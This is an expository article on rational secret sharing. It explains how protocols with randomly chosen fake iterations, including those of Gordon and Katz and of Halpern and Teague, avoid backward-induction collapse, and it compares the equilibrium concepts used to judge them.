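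But if both players expect silence in iteration 20, neither loses anything later by withholding in iteration 19. A player who speaks there learns the secret along with the other player if the iteration is real and gets nothing if it is fake, for an expected payoff of 0.25. A player who withholds learns the secret alone if the iteration is real, which raises the expected payoff to 0.75. So both stay silent in iteration 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier iteration. Withholding therefore gains a player 0.5 even in iteration 1, which she is certain to reach.

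So there can be no last iteration, and the chance that an iteration is real must stay below β* indefinitely. That chance can vary between iterations but must not shrink too fast. Suppose βₖ is 1/(k+1)², giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. All of these are below 1/3, yet half of all runs would never reach a real iteration. Following the protocol would then be worth only 0.5, less than the 0.75 a player can expect from withholding in the first iteration. Gordon and Katz rule out such cases by requiring that players who follow the protocol recover the secret with probability 1.

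Among the rules that remain, a constant chance is the quickest. The probability that a run is still going after k iterations is

(1−β₁)·(1−β₂)·…·(1−βₖ).

If no βₖ exceeds β*, this is at least (1−β*)ᵏ. The expected number of iterations is the sum of these probabilities over all k from 0 upwards, so it is at least

1 + (1−β*) + (1−β*)² + … = 1/β*.

A dealer can get as close to this minimum as he likes by keeping the chance constant and just below β*. Any rule that lowers the chance in some iterations takes longer on average.

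If each iteration has the same chance β of being the real one, given that none before it was, the real iteration is number k with probability (1−β)ᵏ⁻¹·β. This is the geometric distribution, which also describes how many rolls of a die it takes to get a six. Ten fake iterations don't make the eleventh more likely to be real, just as ten rolls without a six don't make a six more likely on the eleventh. Fuchsbauer and colleagues have the dealer draw the number of the real iteration from this distribution before the exchange begins, while Gordon and Katz have the dealer make a fresh random choice in each iteration. The players face the same chances either way, so they can't tell the difference.

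### How long it takes

If β is constant, a run takes 1/β iterations on average. At β = 1/4, the average is four, and more than half of runs end within three. The chance of needing more than ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. At β = 1/5, which allows for guessing among eight secrets, the average is five, and the chance of needing more than ten is about 10.7%. The number of players doesn't affect these figures, unless a larger group includes someone more tempted to cheat.

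The payoffs affect how many iterations the players need. With U+ = 100 and no guessing, they need more than 100 on average, and about one run in a hundred takes more than 458. Kol and Naor explain that in any protocol, the expected length must grow as learning the secret alone becomes more tempting. If it stayed the same, then for a large enough temptation a player would do better to guess which round was the last and withhold her share in that round.

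The length matters more than it appears from these averages, because the model assumes that players don't mind waiting and that every message arrives. Suppose that after each fake iteration there is a 1% chance that the connection fails for good, leaving both players without the secret. In the running example, this lowers the limit on β only slightly, from 0.333 to 0.327. But with U+ = 100, the protocol no longer works. At β = 1/100, about half of all runs fail before the real iteration, so following the protocol is worth only about 0.5, while withholding is still worth 1.

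A smaller β makes cheating less rewarding, but it also makes the run longer and more likely to break down. When U− is 0, a suitable β exists only if the chance of failure per iteration is below U/U+, which is 1% here. Impatience that makes the players value the secret 1% less with each iteration has the same effect as a 1% chance of failure.

Kol and Naor do not let payoffs decline over time, arguing that after many rounds the reduced payoffs would no longer reflect what the players want. Ignoring delay is reasonable for computers that finish an iteration in a fraction of a second. Lost messages are harder to ignore, because the protocol treats a lost share the same way as a withheld one.

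### An unknown end is not enough

Halpern and Teague concluded from their impossibility theorem that the only hope was "uncertainty about when the game will end". They thought that even this would fail for two players, and stated in a corollary to their result on iterated deletion that no practical mechanism exists for a two-out-of-two split, even in a game that can go on forever.

The argument that two players will never send their shares doesn't need a last round. Suppose that every share the dealer issues is a share of the real secret. As soon as player 1 sends hers, player 2 knows the secret. The first step of deletion removes strategies in which a player who already knows the secret sends his share for the first time. Player 1's share can therefore never bring a reply, so the second step removes every strategy in which a player sends a share. The extra opportunities to reward each other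 in an open-ended protocol don't help, because the player who receives the first share has nothing left to gain from the other.

Gordon and Katz think the proof is probably correct but rests on an unnecessary assumption. Halpern and Teague assumed that the dealer hands out only valid shares, which their model does not require. When most iterations are fake, player 1 can send a share without giving away the secret. Player 2 then still needs her in the next iteration, so he has a reason to keep cooperating and she has a reason to earn his cooperation.

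Fake iterations only help if the players can't recognise them in advance. If the dealer announced before each broadcast whether the iteration was real, the protocol would still have a random length and no fixed last iteration. But in a real iteration every player would know that withholding her share was certain to give her the secret, so they would all stay silent, as in a single exchange.

Even an unreliable hint about which iteration is real can lead a player to withhold her share. Suppose the dealer's computer delivers shares quickly in 80% of real iterations and 40% of fake ones. At β = 1/4, a quick delivery raises the chance that the iteration is real from 0.25 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. This is above 1/3, so player 1 should cooperate after slow deliveries and withhold her share after quick ones. The dealer can fix this by lowering β below 1/5, which keeps the chance under 1/3 even after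 a quick delivery. Lowering β makes the protocol longer, however, and no β is low enough if the players can recognise a real iteration with certainty.

Without simultaneous broadcast, player 2 could wait for player 1's share, check whether the value was valid, and stay silent only in the real iteration.

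## How did the first protocol of this kind work, and why did it need three players?

Halpern and Teague's protocol, which came two years before Gordon and Katz's, creates uncertainty by letting chance decide which players send their shares in each iteration. A player who is due to send a share doesn't know whether the others are about to send theirs too. The dealer splits the real secret afresh every time and uses no fake shares, whereas Gordon and Katz's dealer creates the uncertainty by mixing fake shares with real ones.

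The first protocol was designed for three players who need all three shares to recover the secret. It relies on a special feature of that case, which is that nobody learns the secret if only one player reveals a share, because each listener then has two shares and still needs the third.

### Speaking on heads

Halpern and Teague start with a simple version. Each player tosses a fair coin and broadcasts her share if it lands heads. Everyone then has to reveal how their coin landed, and Halpern and Teague assume that nobody can lie about it. The game ends if everyone has the secret or if someone tossed heads but did not broadcast. Otherwise the dealer issues new shares and the players toss again.

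A player who tosses heads but withholds her share learns the secret alone if the other two also tossed heads, which happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise she learns nothing, and the others see her coin and stop for good. With the payoffs from the running example, withholding has an expected payoff of 0.75, while sending her share appears to give 1.

But a player gains less than that by speaking, because the simple version can fail even when everyone is honest. If exactly two coins land heads, the player with tails hears two shares and can combine them with her own to get the secret. The two speakers have only two shares each, and she has no reason to continue. Exactly two heads are three times as likely as three, so in three runs out of four only one player learns the secret.

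A player who gets heads and speaks receives 1 if both others also have heads, and 0 if only one does. If neither does, the game starts again, which is worth 1 on average (everyone learns the secret in a quarter of runs, and she alone learns it in another quarter). Speaking is therefore worth 0.25·1 + 0.5·0 + 0.25·1 = 0.5 on average, so she does better by holding back, and the simple version is not an equilibrium.

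### Three bits and their exclusive-or

The repaired version keeps everyone silent when exactly two coins land heads. Each player secretly picks a bit, which is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. The players then jointly compute the exclusive-or of the three bits, written p, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 if an even number are. Each iteration takes five rounds:

1. The dealer sends each player a signed share from a new three-out-of-three split of the secret.
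2. Each player cuts her bit into two pieces. One piece is a fair coin toss, and she chooses the other so that the exclusive-or of the two is her bit. She privately sends one piece to each of the other players.
3. Each player combines the piece from the player on her right with her own bit, and privately sends the result to the player on her left.
4. Each player works out p. If p and her own bit are both 1, she sends her share to the others.
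5. If p is 0 and nobody spoke, or p is 1 and exactly one player spoke, the players ask the dealer to start again. In every other case they stop, because they have the secret or because someone cheated.

Suppose players 2 and 3 both have the bit 0. Player 3 splits his 0 into the pieces 1 and 1 and sends one to each of the others. Player 2 combines his piece with his own 0 and sends the result, 1, to player 1. Player 1 combines this with her piece from player 3 and gets 0. Player 3's random piece has cancelled out, so she knows that the other two bits are equal, but not whether they are 0 or 1. If her own bit is 1, then p is 1 and she has to send her share of the secret to the others.

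The players have to send the pieces privately, because if they broadcast them, anyone could put the two pieces of each bit back together. Gordon and Katz's own protocol needs only a broadcast channel, which they count as an advantage.

The three bits can come out in eight ways, and only the number of 1s matters:

| Bits that are 1 | Probability | At α = 0.4 | p | Who speaks | Who learns the secret |
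|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1−α)³ | 0.216 | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| One | 3α(1−α)² | 0.432 | 1 | The player with the 1 | Nobody |
| Two | 3α²(1−α) | 0.288 | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Three | α³ | 0.064 | 1 | Everyone | Everyone |

If everyone follows the protocol, either all three players learn the secret or none of them does. The dealer has to replace the shares after each failed iteration. Otherwise, if only player 1 revealed a share in one iteration and only player 2 did in a later one, player 3 would have all three shares.

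### The temptation to stay silent

A player who is due to speak knows that her own bit and p are both 1. The other two bits are therefore both 1, which had a probability of α² beforehand, or both 0, which had a probability of (1−α)². The probability that the others are about to speak is

α² / (α² + (1−α)²).

If they are, she can hold back and learn the secret alone. If they aren't, they will see that p is 1 and that no share has arrived. Neither of them can tell which of the other two players held back, but both stop anyway, and nobody learns the secret. She should therefore speak if

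U > [α² / (α² + (1−α)²)]·U+ + [(1−α)² / (α² + (1−α)²)]·U−.

This is the same bet as in the dealer's version, with the fraction in place of β, so the fraction has to stay below β*. With the running payoffs, β* is 1/3, and the condition becomes 2α² < (1−α)², which holds if α is below √2 − 1, about 0.414. This limit would be lower if a cheater could guess the secret, but Halpern and Teague do not account for this.

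She could also cheat earlier in the iteration, but if she sends no bits, the others stop. If she sends player 3 a false bit in the third round, he gets the wrong value for p. He may then send his share when he shouldn't, but only when the true p is 0. When p is 0, player 2 sends no share, so the cheater can never collect both shares this way.

She can also choose her own bit with different odds. Gordon and Katz note that choosing 1 more often may reveal the secret sooner but doesn't change her payoff, since the model ignores delay. That makes the equilibrium fragile, because a player who minds waiting even slightly would always choose 1. At α = 0.414, this would shorten the average run from about 14 iterations to about 6. The others couldn't see her doing it. But if player 2 suspected it, then whenever his own bit and p were both 1, he would know that player 3's bit was 1 too, and he could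 hold back his share and still be certain to learn the secret. In Gordon and Katz's protocol, the players can't influence the odds.

Halpern and Teague also prove that their protocol survives iterated deletion. In a game without an end, deletion removes only a few kinds of deterministic strategy. A randomised strategy also survives if the player makes random choices only when she lacks some of the shares and isn't sending any. Their protocol meets this condition because the players pick their bits before anyone sends a message.

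### Why it takes so long

All three bits are 1 with probability α³, so a run takes 1/α³ iterations on average, or 5/α³ rounds. With α just below 0.414, that is about 14 iterations and 70 rounds. The dealer-chosen version takes about 3 iterations for the same payoffs, each with one delivery from the dealer and one broadcast.

In most of the extra iterations, the bits come out wrong. At α = 0.414, p is 0 in about half of all iterations, and nobody speaks. When p is 1, six times out of seven only one player speaks, because any of the three can be the one with the 1. A player who is due to speak has a one-in-three chance of being in a real iteration, but only one iteration in 14 is real.

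The gap widens as learning the secret alone becomes more attractive. With U+ = 100, α must be below about 0.091, and a run takes more than 1,300 iterations, compared with just over 100 if the dealer chooses. When U+ is large, the number of iterations grows in proportion to U+ to the power of 1.5, rather than in proportion to U+ as in the dealer's version.

Psomas and colleagues analyse a version with α = 1/3 in which the dealer hands out an endless supply of shares at the start. Each iteration then takes four rounds, and a run takes 27 iterations, or 108 rounds, on average. They also consider a version that stops after a fixed number of iterations, k, in a game where the payoff for learning the secret together is 2ᵏ and the payoff for learning it alone is slightly more than twice that. They conclude that the version with a fixed number of iterations is not an equilibrium, even if players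 ignore gains below some fixed size.

Their proof compares everyone stopping with everyone carrying on, a choice no single player can make. The conclusion is still right, because a player can hold back in the last iteration without fear of punishment. Each extra iteration lowers the chance of reaching the last one by only 1/27, while the amount at stake doubles.

### Three leaders for a larger group

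To handle more than three players, Halpern and Teague divide them into three groups. They pick t players to contribute shares, at least one from each group, and make one contributor in each group its leader. The other contributors privately send their shares to their leader, and the three leaders run the three-player protocol. When a leader is due to broadcast, she broadcasts all the shares she has collected. For example, if nine players need all nine shares, each leader broadcasts three.

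The leaders have all the shares they need, so they could also exchange them privately and leave everyone else out. Gordon and Katz point out that this is a second, unwanted equilibrium. The leaders prefer it because fewer people learn the secret.

With more than three contributors, though, it is an equilibrium only if the ordinary contributors don't mind the leaders knowing something they don't. Under Halpern and Teague's preferences they do mind, so a contributor who expected the leaders to keep the secret to themselves would hold back her share so that nobody learned it. The danger is greater when contributors trust their leaders, because then the leaders get the shares and can break the agreement together.

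Reyzin (2007), in *Rational Secret Sharing*, observes that whatever the protocol, any t players can collude to recover the secret without telling the rest. The group-leader method makes this easier because, in the group of nine, a private exchange needs only the three leaders, where it would normally need all nine players.

Splits in which two shares are enough to recover the secret need a different method, since two contributors can't fill three groups. Halpern and Teague have two shareholders each cut their share into pieces and send one piece to every other player. Each piece comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the sender made the pieces honestly, which reveals nothing else. All the players then run the protocol for a split that needs everyone's share. Gordon and Katz object that this requires at least three people to take part, although two shares are supposed to be enough.

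### Why two players seemed impossible

The protocol fails with only two players who need both shares, because a player who reveals his share alone gives the other the secret. The exclusive-or of their bits would also hide nothing, since each player could combine it with his own bit to work out the other's. Whenever both were due to reveal their shares, both would know it and stay silent.

Halpern and Teague's corollary ruled out this case, even for a game without an end. They derived it from their list of the strategies that iterated deletion removes. That list assumes that any t shares from the same split give the secret. They had no reason to question this assumption, because all the shares in their own protocol are real.

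Gordon and Katz dropped the assumption by using fake shares. In Halpern and Teague's model, where nobody can forge a signature, Gordon and Katz's protocol is an exact counterexample to the corollary.

Halpern himself co-wrote the other refutation that year, in which Abraham and colleagues say that the corollary "seems" to be false. They agree that deletion removes the strategies on the list, but disagree that every working protocol must use one of them, because a player can send a share without knowing whether it is useful.

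In their version, a trusted go-between takes the dealer's polynomial and adds a random one whose value at zero is 0. If the secret is 7 and the dealer's line is 7 + 3x, adding 4x gives 7 + 7x, whose value at zero is still 7. In a fake iteration, the go-between leaves out the dealer's line and hands out shares of 4x alone. These lead to 0, which the players know cannot be the secret. The players can also do the go-between's work themselves using cryptography, but then the protocol is only approximately an equilibrium, because a player has a tiny chance of breaking the cryptography.

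## In what sense is it rational to follow the protocol?

Halpern and Teague's protocol and Gordon and Katz's are both Nash equilibria that survive iterated deletion, the standard Halpern and Teague set in 2004. Iterated deletion removes every strategy that sends a share when the game has a fixed end, but Gordon and Katz's proof shows that it removes very little when the game has no fixed end.

### Why the protocol survives deletion

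Gordon and Katz begin with two players who need both shares. The first step in deleting dominated strategies removes those in which a player keeps sending shares after learning the secret or falsely tells the dealer that the secret has been revealed. They then prove that no other strategy is ever dominated.

Take any two of player 1's remaining deterministic strategies and find the first iteration in which they act differently. One withholds her share there and the other sends it. To show that neither dominates the other, Gordon and Katz construct two opponents. The first stays silent in this iteration. If player 1 withheld too, he speaks in every later iteration, and if she spoke, he never speaks again. The second opponent speaks in this iteration, and goes on speaking only if she spoke as well. At β = 1/4, her expected payoffs from this point are:

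| Player 1's action | Opponent who rewards withholding | Opponent who rewards speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds | At least 1 | 0.75 |
| Speaks | 0 | At least 1 |

The right-hand column is the usual bet. The left-hand column requires an opponent with a peculiar strategy, but deletion can't remove that strategy, because the same argument shows that it isn't dominated.

These opponents work only if player 2 still lacks the secret. He may lack it even if he kept quiet in an earlier iteration while player 1 sent her share, because that iteration may have been fake.

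Gordon and Katz conclude that no randomised strategy is dominated either, but comparing strategies in pairs doesn't establish this. For example, a strategy that earns 1 against each of two opponents is not dominated by one that earns 3 against the first and 0 against the second, or by one that earns 0 and 3. But tossing a coin between those two earns an average of 1.5 against each opponent, so it dominates the first strategy.

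A stricter opponent closes the gap. From the first point of difference on, he speaks as long as player 1 follows a given strategy exactly, and after any departure he stays silent for good. Against him, following the strategy is worth at least 1 and departing from it at most 0.75, so no mixture that ever departs from it can do as well. This works for every strategy that depends only on who has spoken so far, including the protocol.

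### Strategies that should not survive

An opponent like this can save almost any strategy from deletion. Speaking only in odd-numbered iterations survives, for example, because someone might reward exactly that. In *Games For Exchanging Information*, Kol and Naor used this to object to the whole test. Their example is a strategy they call talk-once, in which a player broadcasts her share in the first round and then stays silent forever.

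Suppose there are four players, any three shares reveal the secret, and the dealer issues new shares of the real secret in every round of an endless game. If all four play talk-once, everyone learns the secret in round one. This is a Nash equilibrium, since the other three players' shares reveal the secret whether or not a given player sends hers. It is also as fragile as the equilibrium in a single exchange with spare shares.

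But silence doesn't dominate talk-once. If the other three say nothing in round one and broadcast in round two only when she spoke in round one, talk-once gets her the secret and silence gets her nothing. Kol and Naor call such a group of opponents a "savior". They prove that every deterministic strategy that depends only on who has spoken in earlier rounds has a savior, provided the number of shares needed is more than two and less than n. The saviors' own strategies are of this kind, so they survive as well.

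Kol and Naor also give a version with a random number of rounds. The players broadcast random bits in each round until the bits add up to an even number, then broadcast their shares and send nothing more. Nobody can predict when this will happen, but everyone can tell when it does. This strategy also survives deletion, so neither an unpredictable length nor surviving deletion guarantees that a protocol is stable.

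### Losing by every departure

Kol and Naor propose a stricter test. In a strict Nash equilibrium, a player who departs does worse, where an ordinary Nash equilibrium only requires that she do no better:

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

No secret sharing protocol could literally satisfy this requirement, because a player who has just learned the secret gets the same payoff whether she leaves at once or stays. Kol and Naor therefore compare the protocol only with strategies in which players leave as soon as they know the secret, which they call linger-avoiding. They also ignore differences between strategies in situations that never arise when everyone follows the protocol.

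Talk-once fails this test because a player gets the same payoff by staying silent when everyone else speaks. Halpern and Teague's protocol also fails, since a player can choose her secret bit with different odds without lowering her payoff. Gordon and Katz's version with a dealer passes, although they claimed only that it meets the weaker standard. In their version, a player who lacks the secret can depart from the protocol only by withholding her share, which lowers her payoff by 0.25 on average at β = 1/4.

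Kol and Naor say that a strict best reply beats every alternative by at least some fixed amount, so that small changes in payoffs or beliefs can't upset it. No such amount exists in a protocol with no limit on the number of iterations. A player who plans to withhold only in iteration 50 expects at the start to lose about 0.0000002, because the run will almost certainly be over by then. If she reaches iteration 50, however, her loss from withholding is 0.25 again. She follows the protocol because of the incentive she faces when she has to act, and Kol and Naor have a second notion for that.

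### Still an equilibrium later on

An everlasting equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any history that can arise when all players follow the protocol. Every exact Nash equilibrium has this property, because if a player could gain by deviating from the protocol after a history that has a positive chance of occurring, planning to do so would already raise the player's expected payoff at the start.

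Approximate equilibria are different because they can allow a large gain in a rare event. In the earlier example, the dealer makes iteration 20 real if no earlier iteration was. Before the protocol starts, planning to withhold only at iteration 20 raises a player's expected payoff by about 0.008, so the protocol is an equilibrium for players who ignore gains below 0.01. But it isn't everlasting, because anyone who reaches iteration 20 gains 2 by withholding. Protocols that rely on cryptography have the same problem, since a long enough run gives the players time to break the cryptography.

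Kol and Naor built a scheme that is both strict and everlasting, using shares of unbounded length. In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, they require a protocol for players with limited computing power to be everlasting too, meaning that deviating is never worthwhile, no matter how many iterations have passed.

### Players with limited computing power

Protocols that use cryptography can only be approximate equilibria. In a computational Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient strategy. A negligible amount shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter (roughly, the key length).

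This is awkward to combine with strictness. No program is the only best reply, because another program can send the same messages while also doing some pointless arithmetic. Kol and Naor therefore considered strict equilibrium unsuitable for computational protocols.

Fuchsbauer and colleagues avoided the problem by defining what it means to follow a protocol. A program counts as following it if no efficient test, applied to what the other player sees, can distinguish it from the prescribed program. Player 1 may therefore use pseudorandom numbers instead of random ones, and may send whatever she likes once she has her answer. A protocol is a computational strict equilibrium if it is a computational Nash equilibrium and every efficient strategy that doesn't count as following it leaves the player worse off by more than a negligible amount.

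This also discourages players from hiding messages in the protocol. In Halpern and Teague's protocol, each player sends random pieces of her bit to her neighbours. She could choose those pieces to encode a proposal for a side deal without changing her payoff or anything the others can see. In Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol, each player has exactly one valid message to send at every point, so she can't signal through her choice of valid message.

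They also define stability with respect to trembles, an idea Katz had proposed for ordinary games. Suppose player 2 follows the protocol with probability 1−δ and deviates arbitrarily with probability δ. The protocol is stable if, for some non-negligible δ, player 1 can still do no better than follow it outwardly, though she may privately use any information that player 2's deviations reveal.

In the running example, with the dealer's protocol and no guessing, player 1 does better by following the protocol as long as her doubt δ is below 1/13, or about 7.7%. This holds even for the worst tremble, in which player 2 stays silent in the first iteration, then speaks in all later ones if player 1 withheld and never speaks if she didn't. Following the protocol is then worth 1−δ, and withholding is worth 0.75·(1−δ) + 3δ. In talk-once, some trembles make silence better however small δ is.

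### Is the threat of silence believable?

All these tests assume that the punishment will be carried out. Player 1 speaks because player 2 will stay silent for good if she doesn't, and the tests assess only whether speaking is rational for her given that response. Strict and everlasting equilibria concern what happens while everyone complies. Even Fuchsbauer and colleagues' definition of stability lets a player do anything once the other has visibly deviated from the protocol.

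Kol and Naor acknowledge that their everlasting equilibrium excludes empty promises, such as a promise to cooperate in a known last round, but not empty threats. They give the example of a beggar who threatens to kill himself unless someone gives him money. Carrying out the threat would hurt him more than being refused, so nobody should believe it. Subgame perfection excludes both, because it requires strategies to be rational even at points that the players should never reach.

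The threat of permanent silence is credible. As long as player 1 stays silent, player 2 gains nothing by speaking and may give her the secret, so silence is a best reply to silence in every later iteration. In the dealer's version, where the only cryptography is an unforgeable signature, the protocol satisfies subgame perfection.

Protocols that rely more heavily on cryptography can't meet the same requirement. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* argues that the natural computational versions of subgame perfection are too strong, and proposes a weaker "threat-free" equilibrium that still excludes empty threats. Part of the difficulty is that, for any published public key, some efficient program contains the matching secret key by chance. No fixed program can be a best reply after every history, because one of these programs would do better.

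### Would the players rather start again?

Both players would still do better by agreeing to start again, so player 1 may doubt that the silence will last.

Suppose she expects them to resume with probability q. Withholding is then worth 0.25·3 + 0.75·q, which exceeds 1 when q is above 1/3. The dealer can compensate by lowering β below (1−q)/(3−q). This limit is 0.2 if q is 1/2 and about 0.048 if q is 0.9, in which case the protocol must run for more than 21 iterations on average. If the players are certain to resume, no β works.

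Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name renegotiation. In *Renegotiation-Safe Protocols*, Pass and shelat (2011) adapted the idea to cryptography. In their model, a player whose turn it is to speak may propose a new plan for how everyone plays the rest of the game. A protocol is renegotiation-safe if nobody can gain by proposing a plan that is itself safe from later proposals.

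The difference from Nash equilibrium appears when three players hold shares of a two-out-of-three split and speak in turn. If player 2 alone stays silent, player 3 still speaks and player 1 learns the secret, so following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But once player 1 has spoken, players 2 and 3 both know the secret. Player 2 can propose that neither of them speak, and player 3 will agree, because both prefer that player 1 not learn it. Player 1 should foresee this and keep her share to herself.

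Pass and shelat prove that this is a general problem for fixed-length protocols in which one player speaks at a time. In any such protocol that is renegotiation-safe, the players expect no more than they could get by guessing the secret without communicating. The last speaker gains nothing by sending the last message, so the players can drop it, and the same reasoning then applies to the message before it.

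Their definition works backwards from the last round, so it doesn't directly apply to a protocol without one. Extending it to such a protocol makes the reasoning circular. Suppose following Gordon and Katz's protocol were safe from iteration 2 onwards. Player 1 could then withhold her share in iteration 1 and propose a fresh start, which would be worth 1.5 to her, and the proposal would be safe by assumption. The protocol would therefore be unsafe in iteration 1. Because all iterations are alike, it can't be safe in every one of them. Yet if player 2 expects her to do the same after every fresh start, he has good reason to refuse the first one.

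Pass and shelat avoid this problem by assuming that two of the players never renegotiate. The dealer splits the secret once for each pair of players, and the players reveal the sets of shares in parallel. Each pair speaks last in one of the sets. The order of speaking ensures that no set has t−1 public shares until every other set has at least t−2. If someone proposes a new plan before any set has t−1 public shares, the two players who never renegotiate stop revealing shares, and nobody has enough to recover the secret. If someone does so later, those two complete the set in which they speak last, and everyone learns the secret.

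The threat works here because some players can't be persuaded to abandon it. A device that stops at the first missing share and can't be restarted, even by its owner, would make the threat work in Gordon and Katz's protocol too, but any lost message would then cause a permanent failure.

### Other equilibria of the same game

Even a believable threat doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose. Everyone staying silent is an equilibrium of Gordon and Katz's game, just as it is of a single exchange, and it also survives deletion. With two players who would each rather that nobody learned the secret than that only the other did, this equilibrium is strict, because a player who speaks to a silent partner risks informing him and gains nothing. So none of these tests favours following the protocol over never speaking.

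Everyone does better by following the protocol than by staying silent, which gives them a reason to choose it. Gordon and Katz also remark that, when exactly t players are present, no player prefers any other equilibrium to the protocol. This includes the side deals that are a problem for Halpern and Teague's method for larger groups, in which the leaders exchange the shares among themselves, because fewer than t players cannot recover the secret alone.

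However, the remark is too strong as a statement about all equilibria. Suppose player 1 announces that she will only listen in the first iteration and will follow the protocol afterwards, provided that player 2 speaks from the start. If he refuses, she will never speak. Player 2 gets 0.75 on average by accepting and 0 by refusing, so he accepts. Player 1 gets 1.5, as if she had withheld her share once and player 2 had continued anyway, which is more than the protocol gives her. Neither can gain by departing from this arrangement, so it is an equilibrium.

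She could demand more by insisting on listening for sixteen iterations. If the secret is too long to guess, she then learns it alone about 99 times in 100, and player 2 still does slightly better by accepting than by refusing. He can make the same demand of her. With the payoffs in the running example, both would prefer to toss a coin to decide who gets to make the demand, since each would then expect about 1.5 instead of 1.

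### Rationality and beliefs

Micali and shelat describe this kind of bargaining in *Purely Rational Secret Sharing* (2009). If a secret is worth a thousand dollars to a player when others also learn it and a billion when only he does, he may refuse to take part unless he alone learns it nearly every time. They conclude that a dealer who hands out shares also gives the players a means of bargaining over them.

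Their broader complaint is that all earlier solutions depend on the players' beliefs as well as their rationality. In a Nash equilibrium, player 1's part is a best choice for her if she expects player 2 to play his. If she expects him to follow the protocol while he expects universal silence, she speaks and he only listens, which is not an equilibrium. A strict equilibrium is only "locally stronger", in their words, because strictness makes departing worse for a player without making it more likely that the other player has the same equilibrium in mind.

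How confident player 1 must be that player 2 will follow the protocol depends on how much she minds player 2 alone learning the secret. Suppose she thinks player 2 will follow it with probability p and will otherwise never speak. If her payoff is 0 whenever she fails to learn the secret, she should speak for any p above 0. If her payoff is −1 when only player 2 learns it, her expected payoff is p − 0.25·(1−p) from speaking and 0.75p from withholding, so she should speak only if p is more than 1/2. People who have agreed on a protocol and installed its software will often be that confident, but their confidence comes from the agreement, not the payoffs.

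Micali and shelat wanted a game in which deleting dominated strategies leaves each player with essentially one strategy, so that nobody has to predict which equilibrium the others will play. Their solution for two players uses physical envelopes and a third party who acts only in public and keeps no secrets.

In a simplified version, the dealer splits the secret into two random-looking strings and gives each player an endless supply of sealed envelopes containing one of the strings. Each player hands one envelope to a third party, who opens both in front of everyone if both seals are genuine and destroys them otherwise. Every attempt costs a small fee. A player can't see the other's string while holding back her own, so she has nothing to gain from cheating.

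The full protocol replaces the dealer's seals with ordinary envelopes and digital signatures. The third party first tests some of the strings, using information that the dealer gave to the other player. If the test fails, player 2 has learned which of his strings the third party would have used to recover the secret. In any later attempt he could alter those strings unnoticed, and so learn the secret while player 1 got a wrong one. Player 1 therefore never pays for a second attempt. Since there is only one attempt, player 2 does best to submit his genuine strings, and given that, so does player 1.

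Micali and shelat's protocol takes six rounds no matter how tempting it is to learn the secret alone, while a protocol with a random last round takes longer as the temptation grows. Micali and shelat also require that, under any punishment, a player give up only when every chance of learning the secret has gone, and their protocol meets this requirement. Gordon and Katz's protocol doesn't, because it punishes with permanent silence even though the players could always try again.

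Micali and shelat's protocol relies on secure envelopes, which are a stronger channel than simultaneous broadcast because envelopes can be used to build simultaneous broadcast, but not the reverse. Gordon and Katz had already objected to earlier protocols with envelopes on the grounds that envelopes seem hard to provide unless the players are in the same place. Micali and shelat also have to assume that the players' bargaining has a single solution, so their protocol still depends on an assumption about how the players will settle their differences.

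The protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Teague | Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion | At least three players; dealer active in every iteration; simultaneous messages |
| Gordon and Katz, with a dealer | The same, and also strict by the calculation above | Dealer active in every iteration; simultaneous broadcast |
| Abraham and colleagues, without a go-between | Computational Nash equilibrium, even against groups of fewer than t players | Simultaneous messages; cryptography that stays unbroken |
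| Kol and Naor, *Games For Exchanging Information* | Strict and everlasting equilibrium | Simultaneous broadcast; shares of unbounded length; players leave once they know the secret |
| Kol and Naor, *Cryptography and Game Theory* | Computational equilibrium after any number of iterations | Broadcast; limited computing power |
| Fuchsbauer and colleagues | Computational strict equilibrium, stable with respect to trembles | Limited computing power; no simultaneous messages needed |
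| Pass and shelat | Approximate Nash equilibrium, approximately renegotiation-safe | Two players who never renegotiate |
| Micali and shelat | Essentially one strategy per player survives deletion | Envelopes and a third party who acts in public; a single solution to the players' bargaining |

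## Can the dealer leave without bringing the collapse back?

A dealer splits a secret so that other people can recover it without him. He may be dead or out of reach when they need it, or he may not want to keep a complete copy that a thief could find. A dealer who must issue new shares for every iteration has to stay within reach and keep the whole secret, so he could simply announce it. Gordon and Katz admit that his involvement is inconvenient at best, and at worst "calls into question the motivation for the problem in the first place".

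If the dealer hands out the shares for all the iterations in advance, the collapse returns. A list of 1,000 shares has a last entry, and the players would reason backward from it. Shares with no maximum length can avoid this, but the first solution, which three groups of researchers found in 2006, was to have the players do the dealer's work themselves.

### Joint computation in place of the dealer

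In Gordon and Katz's version, the dealer splits the real secret once, signs the shares, hands them out and leaves. Each iteration then begins with a secure multiparty computation among the players, which does the following:

1. It takes every player's signed share as input, and stops if a signature is false.
2. It combines the shares into the secret without showing the secret to anyone.
3. With probability β it splits the secret again with a fresh random polynomial. Otherwise it splits an invalid value.
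4. It gives each player one of the new shares and reveals nothing else.

The players broadcast the new shares simultaneously, as if the dealer had sent them. If they recover an invalid value, they discard the new shares and enter their original shares again in the next iteration. The computation must also sign the new shares, or a player could broadcast a false one. Gordon and Katz suggest that the dealer split his signing key among the players at the start, so that the computation can reassemble it and sign the shares.

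Without the dealer, the players must supply the randomness for step 3. Abraham and colleagues have each player enter a random string of bits, which the computation combines with exclusive-or. For β = 1/4, two bits each are enough, and the iteration is real if the combined string is 00. For example, if both players enter 01, the strings combine to 00 and the iteration is real, but if player 1 enters 01 and player 2 enters 11, they combine to 10 and it is fake. The combined string is random as long as either player's bits are, so neither player can change the odds alone.

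Each player also enters a random line whose value at zero is 0. The sum of these lines replaces the random line that the go-between supplied in the version described earlier. In a real iteration, the computation adds this sum to the dealer's line and gives out shares of the result, while in a fake one it gives out shares of the sum alone.

A well-known weakness of joint computation between two players is that one may see her result first and stop before the other gets his. This does no harm here, because her result is only one new share, from which she can learn neither the secret nor whether the iteration is real, and by stopping she would lose the other player's cooperation. The players learn something useful only in the broadcast that follows, so the computation itself need not be fair.

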